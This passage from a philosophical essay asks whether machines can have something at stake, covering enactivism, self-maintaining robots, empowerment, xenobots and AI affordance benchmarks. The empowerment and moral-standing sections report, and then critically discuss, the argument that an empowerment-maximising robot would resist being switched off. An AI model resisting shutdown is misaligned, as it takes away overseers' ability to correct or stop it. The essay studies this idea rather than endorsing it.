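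Barandiaran and Almendros allow for norms that don't come from metabolism. A person's habits can also sustain one another and make up an identity that she acts to preserve. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher will struggle over a sentence that has no bearing on her survival. This partly explains how people can care about chess, which is hard to explain with a theory based on staying alive. A network of habits might in principle also sustain itself in something that isn't alive, such as a machine. Barandiaran and Almendros think genuine digital agency may yet be possible, but not in current language models.

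"Transforming Agency" describes large language models as *interlocutor automata*, comparable to a library that talks, rather than as mere parrots. Their output has the structure of purposeful activity because the training text is full of people pursuing purposes, and further training keeps that output within bounds that people can make sense of. The models don't have purposes themselves, but they make a real contribution to conversations with people who do.

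Barandiaran and Almendros use the term *midtended* agency, a blend of "intended" and "extended", for what can result when a program suggests the rest of a sentence while somebody is writing it. The writer may accept the words as what she was about to say and treat them as her own, although she didn't compose them. A notebook, by contrast, only stores thoughts she has already had.

An AI model can help a person find an affordance. Since 2023, the app Be My Eyes has used such a model to describe surroundings to blind people. Suppose a user photographs a waiting room and learns from the app that a chair by the window is free. She walks over and sits down. The affordance is hers because the chair fits her body and she is the one who wants to rest. But she relied on the model to find it, and if the model had been wrong about the chair, she might have fallen.

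Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, would treat the woman and the model together. He argues that language models are relations that extend human agency and help to constitute it, rather than independent agents or mere tools. They can change how people set and pursue their goals, but they still depend on purposes that people have set. This seems a fair description of what happened in the waiting room. It doesn't imply that the chair matters to the model as well as to the woman, and Noller doesn't claim that it does.

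He also warns against assuming that such partnerships are harmonious. Companies design many digital systems to serve commercial interests that differ from their users' interests. The claim that a machine's success counts only for people therefore needs to specify which people, because it may count for the owner at the user's expense. If an app directed the woman to a café that had paid for the recommendation, it would succeed by the owner's standard but fail by hers.

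Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, go further and deny that agency is a property of any individual, human or machine. They draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that people attribute agency to one another in particular settings, and that the attribution can change with the observer. On this view, the useful question is when people start treating an AI system as an agent. They point out that a company may gain from encouraging this, because it can shift blame for what the system does away from the people who built it.

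That is a useful account of responsibility, which people do assign to one another, but it can't settle whether anything matters to the system itself. If everyone in a village agreed that dogs were machines, kicking a dog would still hurt it. Barandiaran and Almendros likewise judge what language models are by how they work and are organised, rather than by social convention.

### When "mimicry" is the right word

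Jaeger's term fits some machines better than others, but a machine's human origin never justifies using it. The guide dog also has a human origin, the girl learned about postboxes from other people, and natural selection shaped human purposes themselves.

When a system's content depends on people, the word "imitation" is justified in some cases. If the vision-language model classifies a chair as something that can be sat on only because "chair" and "sit" often occur together, it is reproducing what people say about chairs, much as the boy reproduced his sister's movement. If its answer changes appropriately when the chair has a cracked leg, it has learned something about chairs, even though it learned it from people. Whether a model is only imitating therefore has to be judged for each model, and even for each object. The charge hardly applies to a robot that learned about ramps by driving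 up them.

Dependence of value matters more, but it isn't enough to make something an imitation either. A hammer's success matters only to people, yet a hammer doesn't imitate anything. The word "imitation" fits when a system's successes matter only to others but it behaves like a creature to which they matter. A robot that whimpered when its battery ran low would be imitating an animal's concern about being fed if nothing were at stake for it. It wouldn't be imitating detection or charging, because it really does detect its dock and its battery really fills.

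## Whether a machine with something to lose would be different

The whimpering robot is only an imitation because it has nothing to lose. Engineers could try to change that by building a robot that permanently loses something if it fails to keep itself working. A few researchers have moved towards this, beginning with a machine that only had to keep four needles near the middle of their range.

### The homeostat

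In 1948, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished a machine he called the homeostat. It had four connected electrical units, each with a magnet that turned a needle. The position of each needle controlled a current that flowed to the other units, so pushing one needle disturbed them all. The needles stood for what Ashby called essential variables, quantities that an animal must keep within limits to survive, such as the amount of oxygen in its blood.

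When a needle went past its limit, a switch replaced some of the unit's electrical connections with others chosen at random. If the needle stayed out, the switch moved again. A single unit is enough to show the principle. Let $x$ be the needle's distance from the middle and suppose it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x,$$

where $a$ depends on the switch. If $a$ is 0.5, a small push grows until the needle hits its limit. The switch then moves, perhaps to a position where $a$ is −0.2, and the needle drifts back. If someone reverses the wiring so that −0.2 becomes +0.2, the needle runs away again and the search resumes. With 25 positions on each of four switches, the real machine had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations to search, and nobody had to tell it which ones would work.

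Williams, who simulated the homeostat for a thesis, describes it as a demonstration of ultrastability, Ashby's name for staying stable by changing connections whenever an essential variable leaves its limits. But a runaway needle did not harm the homeostat. Nothing broke, and Ashby had set the limits himself, whereas an animal that runs out of oxygen dies regardless of where anyone sets the limit.

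### Swapped sensors

People can learn to get around in glasses that distort their view. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo gave a simulated robot a similar problem by swapping its left and right light sensors.

He had used artificial evolution to select a neural network that made the robot approach a series of lights and kept the activity of its artificial neurons within a set range. Whenever a neuron left that range, its connections began to change. After the swap, the robot could no longer find the lights. In most cases its neurons also left their range, so their connections started changing. The robot went on failing for a long time but eventually approached the lights again. It also recovered from drastic changes to the strength of its sensors and motors.

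The robot could recover because its connections kept changing until the neurons were back in range. Evolution had favoured networks whose neurons were in range while the robot approached lights, so a network that settled down was likely to seek light. But the neurons might also have settled while the robot drove in circles.

In 2010, Santos, Husbands and Froese built a version with three neurons and swapped its sensors every 250 seconds (*Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*). At first, their best robot mostly turned on the spot when its sensors were swapped. It improved steadily over about 10,000 seconds, and by the end it could approach lights with the sensors either way round. However, their scoring rewarded robots for failing with swapped sensors in the first half of life and succeeding in the second half. The recovery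 of Di Paolo's robot is more impressive because that robot had evolved only with normal vision and was not selected for recovering from a swap.

Neither robot had anything to lose, since the lights didn't power it and a neuron outside its range wasn't harmed. Froese and Ziemke's objection to limits imposed from outside therefore applies to both. Still, Di Paolo's experiment makes it plausible that a behaviour can become so closely tied to a system's internal stability that the system restores the behaviour after a disturbance nobody prepared it for.

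### Robots that could be damaged

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers should make robots more vulnerable. Most robots are hard and durable, so much of what happens to their bodies has little effect on them. Man and Damasio would build robots from soft materials with sensors throughout, and have them regulate their own condition as animals regulate temperature or blood sugar. A neural network would learn to associate changes inside the body with sights and sounds. It could learn, for instance, that the sight of a sharp table corner predicts a tear in the robot's skin. They suggested that such a machine might judge its actions through something akin to feeling, and might even care about what it does. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, also draws on biology and self-concern to suggest a direction for robotics.

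Man and Damasio's paper proposes a robot but doesn't report on a working one. Softness alone wouldn't achieve much, since a car tyre can also tear. Regulation is more promising, since it would connect damage to everything the robot learns and does. But if the robot can't mend the tear, it depends on a technician, just as the robot with a flat battery does. Man and Damasio also assume, but don't establish, that a robot that regulates damage could come to mind it under the right conditions.

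### Empowerment

Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, look for a value that a robot can work out from its own body and situation, without anyone giving it a task. Empowerment measures how much a robot's choice of action *could* affect what its sensors register afterwards. If $A$ is the action and $S'$ is the next sensor reading, the empowerment of a robot in state $s$ is

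$$E(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(S';A)=\max_{p(a)}\big[H(S')-H(S'\mid A)\big].$$

$H(S')$ is the uncertainty about the next reading, in bits, and $H(S'\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference, $I(S';A)$, is how much knowing the action reduces the uncertainty. It varies with $p(a)$, the probability of choosing each action, so the formula uses the probabilities that make it largest. The robot doesn't have to act with those probabilities, because empowerment measures the options available to it.

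Suppose a robot is in a walled room three squares wide and three squares long. It can stay put or try to move one square north, south, east or west, and if a wall blocks it, it stays where it is. Its sensor detects which square it is on. The result of each action is certain, so $H(S'\mid A)$ is zero, and the empowerment is $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of squares the robot can be on after one action.

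| Situation | Possible squares | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the room | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Middle of a side | 4 | 2.00 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Anywhere, with a flat battery | 1 | 0 bits |

A robot that maximised its empowerment would therefore go to the centre. Having many possible outcomes doesn't increase empowerment unless the robot's actions affect which one occurs. If the centre square were so slippery that every action sent the robot to one of the five squares at random, both uncertainties would be 2.32 bits and the empowerment would be zero. Empowerment would also be zero if someone covered the sensor, because no action would change the reading.

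The formula also works for several actions in a row. On a large open floor, a well-charged robot can reach any of 25 squares within three moves, which gives 4.64 bits. With enough charge for only one more move, it can reach five squares, which gives 2.32 bits. A low battery reduces the robot's empowerment even though nobody has programmed it to treat low charge as bad. In an earlier simulation study, Guckelsberger and a colleague found that agents guided by empowerment could keep themselves running when energy was scarce.

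Guckelsberger and Salge argue that zero empowerment marks the limit of an agent's viability, since an agent that can't affect anything it senses can't do anything to save itself. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero preserves its ability to keep doing so, and they conclude from this circularity that empowerment-driven agents are autopoietic. They also infer that a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to stop anyone from switching it off.

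The claim about autopoiesis is too strong. A radio-controlled car with a camera has plenty of empowerment, but it doesn't produce any of its parts. Zero empowerment also doesn't always mean that a system can't recover by itself. A patient under a general anaesthetic can't act or sense the result, yet her body keeps renewing itself and she usually wakes when the drug wears off. Guckelsberger and Salge do acknowledge that maximising empowerment doesn't make a robot's existence precarious, and that their argument assumes a boundary between the agent and its surroundings.

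More empowerment isn't always better for an organism either. A young barnacle swims freely, then cements itself to a rock and stays there for life. It gives up most of its options, but this is how barnacles normally live. Since a barnacle can do well by giving up options, having options isn't the same as doing well. Empowerment may be a useful guide for a system that already has something at stake, but it doesn't explain how the system came to have something at stake.

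### A full battery and a worn wheel

Guckelsberger and Salge say that maintaining an energy level isn't enough, because someone can switch off a robot whose battery is full. In an interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger says that nothing is good or bad for a system that doesn't have to work to stay in existence. Driving to the dock keeps the charging robot running, but on his view it would also have to maintain its own body.

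Engineers have built machines that do some of what living things do to sustain themselves. EcoBot-III, described in 2010, took in food and water, used microbes to extract energy from the food, and expelled the waste. It had a kind of digestion, but it didn't use the food to rebuild itself. In 2025, Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues described robots made of bars with magnetic ends, which could join into larger shapes and add spare bars to their bodies. One robot used an extra bar rather like a walking stick and moved downhill faster. These robots could grow, but people had to make the bars.

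It is hard to say how much of itself a machine would have to make to have something to lose. A person with a pacemaker depends on a part that her body can't produce or repair, but no one thinks she has less to lose. Human bodies can't make vitamin C either, although most mammals can. A defender of the life-based view can reply that her body still renews most of what keeps her alive, whereas the robot renews almost nothing. The reply is sensible, but it makes self-production a matter of degree. A robot that replaced its worn wheels, then its motors and eventually its circuits would come closer to having a stake in the sense the view requires, with no obvious point at which it acquired one.

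Jaeger (2026), in *The Cyborg Myth*, argues that computers can't become self-producing by controlling the factories that make them. The factory's machines would need other machines to make them, and those would need others, until someone outside supplied what was missing. Cells avoid this regress because their parts produce one another.

But a group of factory machines could form a circle too. If the lathe made parts for the furnace, the furnace made parts for the robot arm, and together they made everything any of them needed, no other machine would be needed to explain where their parts came from. Somebody would have to build the first set, but the first cell also needed an origin outside itself. Such a factory would be extraordinarily difficult to build, and Jaeger is right that present computers are nothing like it. But his argument doesn't show that it is impossible, and in the interview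 he agrees that a device with some capacity for judgement could be built. He expects it to be a very long way off and to have a radically different design.

### Whether a simulation can be precarious

Letting a machine rebuild itself would be much easier in software. In 2010, Matthew Egbert and colleagues simulated a bacterium that tumbled more often when its metabolism used more energy than it gained. Because its behaviour depended on the state of its metabolism rather than on a receptor for one chemical, it could respond to both food and poisons. The simulated bacterium fits the idea of adaptivity better than real *E. coli* does, although no living thing was at risk of starving.

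Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production, but he denies that this makes anything precarious. An algorithm needs no energy of its own to persist. People can store, delete and reload it as often as they like without affecting how well it works. He traces this to the separation of hardware and software. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on many machines and the same machine can run many programs. In a cell, however, genes guide the production of enzymes, and the cell needs enzymes to read and copy the genes. The cell's "software" produces the "hardware" that reads it, so nobody could take either one out and run it elsewhere.

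A defender of simulated life can say that restoring a copy is an intervention from outside the simulation. Inside it, the bacterium keeps its organisation only through its own activity, and it falls apart if that activity stops. If a hospital could rebuild people from stored records, dying without being rebuilt would still be bad for them. So being able to back up a system isn't enough to show that it has nothing to lose.

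The more serious difficulty is that the simulated food doesn't sustain anything physical. The computer calculates the state of the dish whether the bacterium is thriving or has dissolved, and it draws power from the wall socket either way. A real bacterium's food powers the processes it uses to find more food. Anyone who bases significance on precariousness therefore has a good reason to require a physical system, although someone who thinks only the pattern matters will not accept this.

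The argument is much weaker against robots than against programs. Jaeger says that putting software into a robot doesn't remove the separation, because people also have to supply the sensors, motors and rules that connect them. But if anything here has a stake, it is the whole robot. Being able to copy its program doesn't make the robot indestructible, just as a complete record of a woman's genes wouldn't make her immortal.

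Software can also depend on the particular hardware it runs on. The evolved circuits that picked up radio signals relied on stray electrical effects in one board and laboratory. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested in 2022 that engineers could save energy by letting each machine learn to exploit the quirks of its own hardware. He called this *mortal computation*, because what the machine learned would be lost when the hardware failed. Such a machine would in one sense have something irreplaceable to lose, but that doesn't mean the loss would harm the machine, just as burning the only copy of a diary harms only the people who care about it.

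### Habits that keep themselves going

Some enactivists think something other than metabolism could sustain an autonomous identity. Barandiaran and Moreno begin with metabolism as a possible natural origin of purposes and norms, but they add that more complex behaviour requires a nervous system and that adaptive regulation must be partly independent of the processes it regulates. That leaves room for patterns of behaviour with norms of their own, and Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits might be a higher form of autonomous identity. He later developed the idea with Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran in their book *Sensorimotor Life* (2017).

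A habit is self-sustaining when performing it strengthens whatever produces it. Suppose a habit loses 1 unit of strength every minute and gains 5 each time the robot performs it (the numbers are invented). If the robot performs it every four minutes, the habit gains 5 units for every 4 it loses, so it grows. If the robot performs it only every six minutes, the habit loses 6 units for every 5 it gains, so it fades. The habit is precarious in the sense that it disappears unless the robot performs it often enough.

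Egbert and Barandiaran simulated a robot of this kind in 2014. The robot stored points, each recording a combination of sensor readings and motor activity and how the motor activity had changed there. Points close to its current combination steered the robot, and a point faded unless the robot returned to it. A pattern of movement could therefore last only if moving that way through its surroundings led the robot to repeat the pattern. Egbert and Barandiaran designed the rules for strengthening and fading, but they didn't have to specify a particular habit as the goal.

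In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama derive a standard of error from the way such patterns depend on one another. Their example is a well-known mistake infants make. A baby who has repeatedly found a toy under box A sees an adult hide it under box B, but reaches for A again. On their account, the baby fails by her own standard because her habit of reaching for A doesn't fit with her other goals and ways of acting. They offer this as an alternative to deriving norms from evolutionary history.

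This account of error is attractive, and it could apply to a robot without a metabolism. It is less convincing as an account of what is good for a system. Biting one's nails can strengthen the habit, but the habit's survival isn't usually good for the person. Similarly, a simulated robot might get stuck driving round a corner of a room, with each lap strengthening the pattern. Someone who blocked its path would end the habit, but it would be odd to say they had harmed the robot.

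Barandiaran can answer that a single habit isn't an identity, and point to the argument he made with Almendros that a person's habits together form one. But people also have living bodies and feelings, and nobody has yet shown that a network of habits would make anything matter to a system that had neither.

### Whether meaning can change what happens next

Suppose a robot does have something to lose. Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, take up a problem that would remain, which is how meaning could make any difference to what the robot does. In many models, the next state of a system follows entirely from its current state and its input:

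$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,x_t).$$

If $s_t$ and $x_t$ determine what happens next, there seems to be no role left for meaning. A robot with a low battery turns towards the dock because of a voltage, a program and its sensor readings. Adding that the dock matters to the robot wouldn't change the prediction of what it does.

The argument works well against meanings that exist only in an observer's description. If a programmer renames the variable "hunger" to "x7", the robot behaves the same way. But the argument also casts doubt on whether anything has meaning for bacteria. A biochemist could in principle use the cell's chemistry to explain each tumble, without mentioning that sugar is good for the cell.

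Froese and Taguchi look for a revised concept of nature. They say their proposal is a small step for a science that already studies inherently unpredictable systems, but has profound implications for our understanding of reality. However, unpredictability alone wouldn't make a robot's movements more meaningful. If an engineer connected a robot to a Geiger counter so that radioactive decay decided some of its movements, those movements would only be random.

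A less drastic reply is that meaning doesn't have to be something added to $s_t$ and $x_t$. If sugar is significant for the cell because the cell uses it to renew itself, that significance is already part of the cell's physical condition. It may make no difference to the next tumble, but it makes a large difference over the following days, because a cell that reaches only useless chemicals will stop swimming. The same reply can be given for a robot that rebuilds itself. Someone who thinks that mattering requires more than a contribution to self-maintenance, such as conscious concern, can't use this reply. For that person, Froese and Taguchi's problem is part of the general problem of how consciousness can affect a physical world.

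### Mixtures of cell and machine

Living material gives engineers another way to build a machine with needs. In 2020, Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Joshua Bongard made xenobots, moving objects less than a millimetre across, from the skin and heart muscle cells of frog embryos. A program tested many body shapes in simulation and selected those that moved well, and the team shaped clumps of real cells to match. The muscle cells contracted and pushed the xenobots along. The xenobots lived for days on food stored in their cells and could close a wound.

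Bongard and Levin argued in 2021 that the traditional contrast between living things and machines depends on an outdated picture of machines as simple, rigid and predictable. Xenobots do make it harder to use "machine" as the opposite of "organism", since people designed their shape but the cells maintain themselves. They are less of a problem for the life-based view, because it is based on how a system is organised and so xenobots can count as alive. In xenobots, the designers' goal is also separate from the system's own stake. The designers wanted them to travel across a dish, but running out of stored food would be bad for the cells whether or not they had travelled anywhere. It is less clear whether the xenobot as a whole has a stake beyond that of its cells, though the way it heals is some evidence that it does.

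*Hybrid Life* (2022) describes another division, between organisms with machines attached and robots with biological parts. A cockroach carrying electronics that steer it is in the first group, and it can still starve. In the second group, researchers have mounted a moth's antenna on a small drone to let it follow a smell. The antenna stays alive for a few hours at most, and finding the source of the smell does not feed it. A robot can therefore contain living cells without its behaviour serving their needs.

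*The Cyborg Myth* concerns the reverse process, replacing a person's neurons one by one with artificial devices. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers used versions of this thought experiment to argue that a mind doesn't depend on biological material. If each device does what the old neuron did, there seems to be no point at which the mind would disappear. Jaeger objects that nobody could list everything a neuron does, because its behaviour depends on its history and surroundings. He adds that each replacement would take time and might interrupt something essential, since no one can shut down a living brain to change its parts.

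These are good reasons to doubt that engineers could carry out the experiment, but they don't show what would happen if the devices did match everything relevant to the mind. Jaeger says that those who believe the replacement would work have to prove it by doing it. In the interview, he allows that someone with a number of artificial neurons would remain the same person, at least for a while, and he doesn't claim that complete replacement is impossible. He points out that the devices, unlike cells, would need outside maintenance, but it isn't obvious that depending on it would make the person care less about what happened to her.

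### Stakes and moral standing

If a machine could really be better or worse off, people might owe it something. *The Cyborg Myth* dismisses concern for the welfare of AI systems as misplaced care for "lifeless machines". *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) ties consciousness to the boundary that a living system produces for itself, and defends switching off a machine that only seems sentient. Both argue that a machine that does not produce itself has no experience, and therefore no moral claim.

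The weak step in the argument is the one from self-production to experience. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* offers some evidence from artificial limbs. Between 90% and 98% of amputees vividly feel a phantom limb, and successful users of artificial limbs found them unnatural at first. One compared the experience to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". The paper calls this only a mild analogue of replacing the brain, and even that may overstate the similarity. People feel phantom limbs because they have lost a limb, whether or not they wear an artificial one, and a new limb may feel strange because it sends few signals to the brain. This evidence is about how living people experience artificial parts, so it has very little bearing on whether a wholly artificial system could have experiences. Jaeger, too, acknowledges that his view of consciousness needs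 more empirical support, although he says that today's computers can't be sentient by design.

The opposite inference, from self-maintenance to moral standing, also has a gap. *E. coli* maintains itself, but few people think they wrong the bacteria when they disinfect a kitchen. Most would want to know whether a being can feel before giving its interests much weight. A robot that rebuilt itself could likewise have something to lose but no moral claim. The kind of robot Man and Damasio propose would raise a more serious question if its self-regulation produced feelings, but nobody has demonstrated that it would.

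A machine's resistance to being switched off can't show whether it feels anything. By Guckelsberger and Salge's reasoning, a robot that maximised its empowerment would resist because being switched off would reduce its options to zero. A programmer could write a rule to maximise empowerment for a machine that felt nothing, and a machine that did feel something might have no such rule and not resist.

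## What tests can and cannot show

A machine's resistance to being switched off is poor evidence that anything matters to it. Researchers have other tests, and nearly all of them check whether a system can work out what someone could do with an object or in a place. One of the earliest was designed to test a theory about people.

### A sweater full of leaves

In 2000, the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson asked people how sensible they found some short stories. In one, Marissa forgets to bring her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with leaves. In another version, she fills it with water. Most participants had probably never come across either idea before, but they rated the leaves as far more sensible.

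Glenberg and Robertson then tried latent semantic analysis, a program that represents words and passages as vectors calculated from the texts in which the words appear. By its measure, the leaves fitted the story no better than the water. They took this as evidence that people understand such stories by considering what a body could do with the objects, and that a program can't learn this from patterns of words.

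In 2022, Cameron Jones and colleagues repeated the test with newer language models. Only GPT-3 distinguished the workable endings from the unworkable ones, and it accounted for only about a third of the effect on people's ratings. But GPT-3 had learned from text alone, so text must contain some of the information. People also outperformed the models on *TEXT2AFFORD* (2024), a later test of the same kind of knowledge.

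### Two thousand questions about pictures

*Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) introduced A4Bench, a set of 2,000 questions about pictures. Of these, 1,282 concern fairly stable properties, such as whether a surface is firm enough to walk on. The other 718 concern either possibilities that change with time, culture or the person (a stroller can seat an infant but not an adult) or objects that look like something else (a pillow that looks like a fire hydrant).

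The best of 17 models, Gemini 2.0 Pro, got 18.05% of the questions exactly right. Human participants scored between 81.25% and 85.34%, and random guessing would give 5.55%. Newer models have superseded all 17, so these scores describe the technology of early 2025 and don't show what current models can do.

The gap was also partly a product of the scoring. A question can have several correct options, and the model gets credit only if it picks exactly the right set, without being told how many there are. Suppose a question has five options and a model judges each one correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole question right 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A person who judges each option correctly 97% of the time will get it right 86% of the time (0.97⁵). These rates are invented, but they show how a much smaller difference on each option could produce a gap as wide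 as the published one.

Wang and colleagues also had experts and models take turns revising the questions until a model got them wrong. This kept the benchmark difficult, but it favored questions that models get wrong. If they had revised the questions until people failed, people would have done worse too.

Some of the questions are also only loosely about affordances. One sample question, evidently about a compass, gives five options for describing its affordance. One option is that it uses the Earth's magnetic field, which is how a compass works, not something anyone can do with it.

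Most of the models did worst on the questions about individual differences, and these results are harder to explain away. These questions come closest to Gibson's idea of affordances, because the answer depends on whose body it is. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 12.32% and Gemini 2.0 Pro got 4.43%, compared with 76% to 82% for people.

### Bodies and roles described in words

*Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez, 2026) tested three vision-language models from 2025 on what robots with unusual bodies could do with different objects. A typical prompt described a cylindrical robot, 30 cm wide and 50 cm high, that could scoop up anything lighter than a kilogram and no wider than itself. Other robots could push, lift, cut, pick or collect things. The test covered 100 kinds of object in real and computer-generated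 scenes, and people decided which answers were right.

The researchers scored the answers with a measure called F1, which penalises both wrong answers and omissions. If $TP$ is the number of correct answers, $FP$ the number of wrong ones and $FN$ the number of omissions,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Suppose a robot could push ten of the objects in view. A model that names four of them, plus one that the robot couldn't push, scores 8/(8 + 1 + 6) = 0.53.

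Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average for the unusual bodies, at 0.50. Claude Opus 4.1 did best for a humanoid robot with all the capabilities of a person, scoring 0.53. The humanoid score is probably too low, because the answer key contained only pushing, picking and lifting. Throwing, for example, got no credit as an answer for a tennis ball.

With the unusual bodies, the models mostly left out things that the robot could do. They did use the descriptions to some extent, since they were much better at recognising what the scooping and pushing robots could handle than at cutting and lifting. Claude and GPT-5 wrongly said that the lifting robot could lift things off the ground, although it could only lift what it could get underneath. But in the whole dataset only one kind of object counted as liftable for that robot, so this result is less secure than it looks. All three models also suggested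 cutting golf balls and screwdrivers with a robot that could cut only paper, plastic or wood. (Golf balls have plastic covers, so the models had some excuse.)

This is a better test of affordances than asking what a chair is for, because a model that only repeats what people do with things will fail it. However, Jones and colleagues describe the robots' special tools as modifications they envisage for an existing robot, so the answer key records what people thought the robots would be able to do. Each robot's body also exists only as a sentence in the prompt, so replacing "30 cm" with "60 cm" changes the right answer without changing the model.

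Other experiments describe a role to the model instead of a body. Farzulla (2026), in *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models*, shows how easily such experiments can go wrong. The first version, from March 2026, asked a model about 479 photographs in seven ways, for instance from the viewpoint of a chef or a wheelchair user. Farzulla concluded that more than 90% of what the model reported depended on the context, but withdrew that claim in September.

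The original analysis compared two answers by dividing the number of words they shared by the number of different words in both together. But 363 of the 3,213 readable answers listed no objects, most of them under the chef prompt, and the program treated an empty answer as sharing nothing with any other. Excluding the 22% of comparisons this affected raised the average overlap from 0.095 to 0.121. That is still low, but the method also counts "couch" and "sofa" as having no overlap, so low overlap doesn't mean that the content changed. The empty answers also accounted for most of the prominence of a supposed "Culinary Manifold" in the answers.

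Farzulla then ran a better experiment with 48 new photographs. Two small models answered in each of four roles, with two wordings of the question and two random seeds, which produce different answers to the same prompt. The table gives the average difference between answers to the same photograph. Identical answers have a difference of zero, and answers to different photographs had an average difference of about 0.86.

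| What changed | Qwen3.5-9B | LLaVA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.315 | 0.284 |
| Wording | 0.300 | 0.311 |
| Random seed | 0.295 | 0.341 |

Giving Qwen a different role changed its answers only slightly more than rewording the question did, and the difference could be due to chance. Giving LLaVA a different role changed its answers less than asking the same question again did.

Whether this is a failure to adapt depends on the photograph. A staircase offers different things to a wheelchair user and a chef who can walk, but an apple offers them much the same thing. The prompts also told the models to give an ordinary use when the role didn't suggest a special one. Nobody judged whether the uses were possible, so the experiment can't distinguish cases where a model ignored a relevant role from cases where the role correctly made no difference.

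### Whether pictures help

People learn about objects by seeing and handling them, so training on pictures might teach a model things that text alone doesn't. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* with 1,400 multiple-choice questions, written in words only so that they could compare both kinds of model on the same questions. One question is whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Another is which of four fruits has the roughest skin.

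Each of four text-only models scored lower than the image-trained model built on it, but only by 2.32 percentage points on average. The highest-scoring model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69.04%, while people got 86%. These models are now out of date.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher than people on questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, such as which food is least likely to taste bitter (91.63% against 88%). Surprisingly, it scored much lower than people on questions about vision, the one sense for which it had some training (60% against 85.2%). The models had most trouble with rotating symbols, folding shapes and the positions of limbs.

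The models' weaknesses don't correspond to the senses they lack. People have written much more about bitter food than about the position of their own limbs. Yang and colleagues point out that image-trained models usually learn from still pictures with captions, which rarely show what happens when something turns or folds. The small gain from image training is therefore weak evidence about what a model could learn by moving a body of its own.

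After training on part of the test, GPT-4o Mini raised its score on the rest from 58% to 79%. On questions about the properties of colours it scored 100%, while people scored 66%. It had probably learned which answers the question writers preferred, as well as something about colour.

### Comparing networks with brains

Clemens Bartnik, Iris Groen and their colleagues looked for affordances in the brain. *Representation of locomotive action affordances* (2025) compares people's judgements, brain scans and neural networks on six ways of getting around. People in a scanner looked at photographs of indoor and outdoor places and, according to the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), pressed a button to indicate whether a place invited them to walk, cycle, drive, swim, boat or climb. The group's earlier conference abstract, *Unveiling task-dependent action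 affordance representations* (2024), describes 152 people who labelled pictures and 20 who saw 90 of them in the scanner.

A brain scan and a network's activity are too different to compare directly, so the team compared how similar the pictures are to one another in each. A lake and a swimming pool contain different things, but people can swim in both. If a part of the brain responds similarly to these two and differently to a road, it may be grouping places by what people can do there. For each of the 4,005 pairs that 90 pictures form, researchers can measure how similar the two pictures are in the brain, in people's labels and in a network, and then check how well these similarities agree.

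Parts of the visual cortex that respond to scenes grouped the pictures by action. Objects, surface materials and types of scene couldn't account for this, and it happened whatever task people were doing in the scanner. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes matched people's grouping by action less well than people's grouping by objects. Training on action labels brought the networks closer to people's judgements, but none matched them fully. Bartnik and Groen (2023) had already found a similar gap with 231 photographs.

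*Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* also found networks weaker on action. Its networks, whose units have a spatial layout like the brain's, reproduced the visual cortex's division between animate and inanimate things but not its arrangement of objects by action. They had been trained on object recognition, so this may reflect their training more than any limit on what networks can do. *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) attributes affordance understanding in vision models to geometric structure combined with learned information about how people interact with objects, which suggests that training might need to add both.

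Groen argues that people connect what they see with their experience of a physical world, whereas AI models exist only in a computer. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing networks that learned by controlling a moving body with networks trained on the same scenes without one. If the networks with a body matched the brain better, that would be good evidence for her explanation.

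Even a perfect match would only show that a network groups places as people do. *E. coli* has no visual cortex, so it would fail any such comparison, but hardly anyone thinks this shows whether sugar matters to it.

### Changing the system instead of the question

The tests of models described so far change the picture, the question or the training data. To find out what the environment offers the system itself, researchers would have to change the system, for example by altering its body, running down its energy, damaging it or taking away its reward.

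The table shows the results we would expect under each view from an animal or from the robot that learned to use a ramp to reach its charger. A dagger (†) marks a sentence inferred from the view rather than stated by one of its defenders.

| Change | Self-maintenance is necessary | Fit is enough | Trained goals are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body gets wider | An animal adjusts, because getting stuck could harm it.† A robot may adjust too, but gains nothing by it.† | Fewer gaps are passable from that moment.† A system that perceives its own affordances soon stops trying the others.† | The robot still tries gaps that fitted its old body.† These attempts are errors, which more training can correct.† |
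| Energy runs low | An adaptive system acts to protect its margin of survival. | Food or a charger offers what it did before.† Only the use of it changes.† | The robot behaves differently only if its charge level made a difference in training.† |
| A part breaks | Other parts of the system repair or replace it. | Some affordances disappear.† A flexible system finds other ways to use the rest.† | The robot keeps its goal, and may find another way to reach it.† |
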